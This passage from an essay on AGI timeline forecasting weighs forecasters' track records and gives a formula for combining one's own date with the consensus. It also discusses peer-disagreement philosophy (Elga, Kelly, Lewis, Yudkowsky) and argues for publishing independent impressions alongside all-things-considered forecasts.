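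However, most of those questions weren't about AI. On the four AI results, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and the experts also expected advanced AI sooner. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, since the four results had a common cause. The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030.

The AI Digest survey avoids the objection because it was almost entirely about AI. Epoch AI split the participants into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The later group's benchmark forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The earlier group predicted higher scores, at least on FrontierMath, but was no more accurate overall.

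Lifland's disagreement with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, helps explain how this can happen. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, while Lifland's median at the time was about 2031. They disagreed more about what high benchmark scores would mean than about how fast scores would rise. If Erdil is right that a system can score very well on benchmarks and still be far from replacing workers, then a perfect record of predicting those scores is little evidence that a forecaster's date for AGI is right.

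The length of the forecast also matters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a big advantage, but the researchers' date for HLMI is about 16 years away. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-range forecasters are also good long-range ones and found none either way.

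Forecasting skill doesn't even carry over reliably between kinds of short-range question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test of AI systems that could already forecast ordinary events well. The systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a given party won an election. People may be more consistent than those systems, but that would need to be tested.

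The 2016 survey's forecasts scored well on narrow tasks, which Levermore took as a slight reason to distrust dates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than the experts' own. The survey put HLMI 45 years away, so the range runs from 30 to about 67 years, or from 2046 to 2083. The researchers now say 2042, which is earlier than that range. If the new date is right, they were badly wrong about HLMI in 2016 despite their accuracy on narrow tasks such as laundry and poker.

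Forecasters with good records seem to know this. When Cotra found that AI was beating her predictions for 2026, she wrote that she shouldn't mechanically raise her probability of more extreme developments. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

### How much weight should one's own date get?

Someone who has worked out her own date doesn't have to choose between it and the consensus. She can take a weighted average, and there is a formula for the best weight. Let *m* be the typical size of her errors in years, *c* the typical size of the consensus's errors, and *r* the correlation between the two. If she gives her own date a weight of *w*, the variance of the combined error is

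w²m² + (1 − w)²c² + 2w(1 − w)rmc.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (c² − rmc) / (m² + c² − 2rmc).

Suppose her dates are typically wrong by 12 years, the consensus is typically wrong by 8, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The weight on her own date is then (64 − 48)/(144 + 64 − 96) = 16/112, or about 14%. If she thinks 2035 and the consensus is 2042, she should settle on 2041.

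Combining her date with the consensus helps very little. It reduces the typical error from 8 years to 7.86, or by less than two months. The table shows how the best weight on her own date changes with the inputs.

| Her typical error | Consensus's typical error | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 8 years | 31% | 14% | −24% |
| 8 years | 8 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
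| 6 years | 8 years | 64% | 77% | 110% |

A forecaster's own date should get more than half the weight in an average with the consensus only if she is more accurate than the consensus, however correlated their errors are. Being more accurate than most of the people who make up the consensus isn't enough, because their average is usually more accurate than most of them too.

The negative weight means that if her date is earlier than the consensus, the best estimate is *later* than the consensus. At a correlation of 0.8, her errors are largely an exaggerated form of everyone else's, so an earlier date from her suggests that both are too early. The inputs are guesses, so nobody should act on this result, but it is a reason to be suspicious of a forecaster who has the same information as everyone else and just reacts to it more strongly.

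An ordinary member of a large group should give her own forecast a weight of zero and adopt the consensus. If all the members' errors are the same size and equally correlated with one another, the average already contains whatever is useful in her forecast. In the 12-year and 8-year example, an ordinary member's errors would have a correlation of two-thirds with those of the consensus. The woman in the example got a weight of 14% because her errors were slightly less correlated with the consensus than that.

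For AGI, all three inputs are unknown. Estimating them would require known arrival dates for many comparable technologies, with forecasts from the same people for each one, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The formula also assumes that neither forecast is biased early or late on average. If the consensus consistently predicts AI progress too late, as it did on recent benchmarks, correcting for that bias directly would be better than averaging the consensus with an individual's forecast.

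It is hard to show that one forecaster is better than another, even with many settled questions. If an individual's Brier score were truly 0.03 better than the consensus's, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, it would take about 400 questions for the advantage to reach two standard errors. In the Metaculus contest, the professionals' lead over the best bots was so small compared with the variation between questions that Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which is far too high to show that the professionals were better.

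### What to do when an equal disagrees

Philosophers have debated the same choice without assuming that anyone knows the error sizes. They ask how a person should respond to disagreement from an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it.

In a 2007 paper, Adam Elga defended what he called the equal weight view, which says that if, before a disagreement, you thought the other person as likely as you to be right in a dispute of this kind, you should still think so afterwards. Elga asks us to imagine two people with equally good eyesight who watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them always gave her own judgement a 70% chance of being right when they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would conclude that she had been right in about seventy and was therefore the better judge. She would have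 reached this conclusion just by trusting herself more, since nobody had checked which horses won.

Thomas Kelly replied that the equal weight view gives the original evidence no weight. Suppose Ann and Ben have studied the same evidence on whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Ann says 60% and Ben says 20%, and the evidence, properly weighed, supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 40%, which gives Ann's mistake as much weight as Ben's good judgement. Worse, if Ben had made the same mistake and also said 60%, both should stay at 60%, and their bad inference would count as reasonable just because they had both made it. Kelly thinks the right probability depends on both the evidence and the fact that a capable person read it differently, so Ben should raise his forecast a little and Ann should lower hers a lot. He accepts that if many people independently reached the same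 answer, their agreement could outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

Kelly's view is hard to apply because Ann feels just as sure as Ben does. It describes what each of them ought to believe, but gives neither a way to find out who made the mistake. They can sometimes find the mistake by going through the argument together and looking for the step where they disagree. If Ann has counted an AI system's test score twice, she will probably see it when Ben points it out. This is a good reason to value forecasts that come with reasoning, which the headline dates from ESPAI don't.

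Elga didn't think his view required much compromise in complicated disputes. People who disagree about a big question usually disagree about many smaller ones connected with it, so neither regards the other as a peer. This describes AI forecasters well. Someone who thinks benchmark trends are the best guide to AGI will have a low opinion of someone who ignores them, and vice versa. Elga's exception is realistic, but it conveniently lets people discount anyone who disagrees with them on enough related questions.

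### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis extended the equal weight view in a 2017 essay defending epistemic modesty. He argued that people should treat their own opinion as one among many, and weigh all of them by how reliable their holders are. An outsider who heard that two equally reliable people disagreed would have no reason to side with either, and being one of the two shouldn't give you a reason. On this view, the ordinary group member's weight of zero is correct, however persuasive she finds her own argument.

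Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He advises asking whether the people behind a consensus have both the means and the incentive to get it right. Short-term share prices pass this test because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. In his opinion, the Bank of Japan's monetary policy failed it because the bank's officials lost nothing personally by getting the policy wrong. An outsider who thought the policy too tight could therefore reasonably trust their own view.

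By this test the AI consensus doesn't look strong. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey got $50 whatever dates they gave, and nobody will later reward the accurate ones. The persuasion tournament did more to encourage good forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that for questions about the distant future it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought without making anyone wait decades for the answer, but it can't reward someone for being right when all the others are wrong.

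A weak consensus doesn't make its critics right. Most individual forecasters also face no penalty for predicting the wrong date, and some sell books or raise money by predicting an early one. For every person who has noticed a real flaw in the experts' view, several others probably only believe they have. The tournament's median forecast did much better than a typical participant's, though most participants presumably thought they had good reasons for their answers.

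Yudkowsky also argued that modesty is hard to apply because one has to decide whom to defer to. This is a serious problem for AI timelines, because the groups compared earlier gave median dates from 2030 to 2098. A person who distrusts her own judgement about AI still has to use it to choose among them. Lewis could answer that she should weight all these groups by their reliability, which is sensible, but nobody has measured how reliably they predict arrival dates.

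The case for preferring an individual's forecast is good when it rests on something specific that other people can check. The individual may have seen evidence that the consensus doesn't reflect. The latest ESPAI answers date from December 2024, so almost anyone who has followed AI since then knows things that the respondents didn't. The individual may be able to point to a fault in how the organisers produced the consensus number, such as the effect of asking about tasks instead of occupations. Or they may have a long record on similar questions, which deserves attention even if it is uncertain how well it carries over to AGI. A compelling argument alone is weaker support than it feels, because people who forecast very different dates all have compelling arguments.

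### Why publish an independent impression?

Acting on the all-things-considered view is usually wise, but if everyone also publishes it, the consensus lags behind the evidence. The lag was noticeable in the earlier example, where members gave their own research half the weight, and it is much worse when they give it 14%. If the consensus is 2042 and the dates from members' own research average 2035, the first round of published dates averages 2041, and the average takes five rounds to move halfway to 2035. If members had all published the dates from their own research, the average would have been 2035 in the first round.

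Readers can't easily undo a forecaster's adjustment toward the consensus. Few forecasters say what weight they gave their own date. A reader who knows that a forecaster gave hers one-seventh of the weight can work backwards from 2041 to 2035, but any error in the published date is multiplied by seven. If that date was rounded to the nearest year, the recovered date could be off by up to three and a half years in either direction.

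By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who does months of research and combines the result with the consensus improves her own estimate by less than two months, so she might reasonably decide not to do the research. If everyone makes that choice, the consensus becomes an average of people's beliefs about the consensus. Most of the benefit of an independent forecast goes to other people, and only if the forecaster publishes it.

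Readers may mistake an independent impression for advice. A forecaster who says "2029" when she would plan for 2036 could frighten people or make them complacent, depending on the subject, and she may not want her name attached to a date she doesn't fully believe. She can avoid both problems by publishing both dates and labeling them, which takes one more sentence.

The AI Futures Project already does something close to this. For *AI 2027*, Lifland's model put a superhuman AI programmer in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model probably had mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In the August 2026 update, another forecaster reported that the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model seemed too confident. Readers who trust the model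 more than the forecasters do can use its original figures.

An independent impression is most useful when it comes with shorter-term predictions that could prove it wrong. The AI company Anthropic has forecast that very powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this only about a 6% chance. It credits the company for naming a date, but says it would have been better to also predict what would happen along the way. Outsiders could then have started judging the forecast long before the date arrived.
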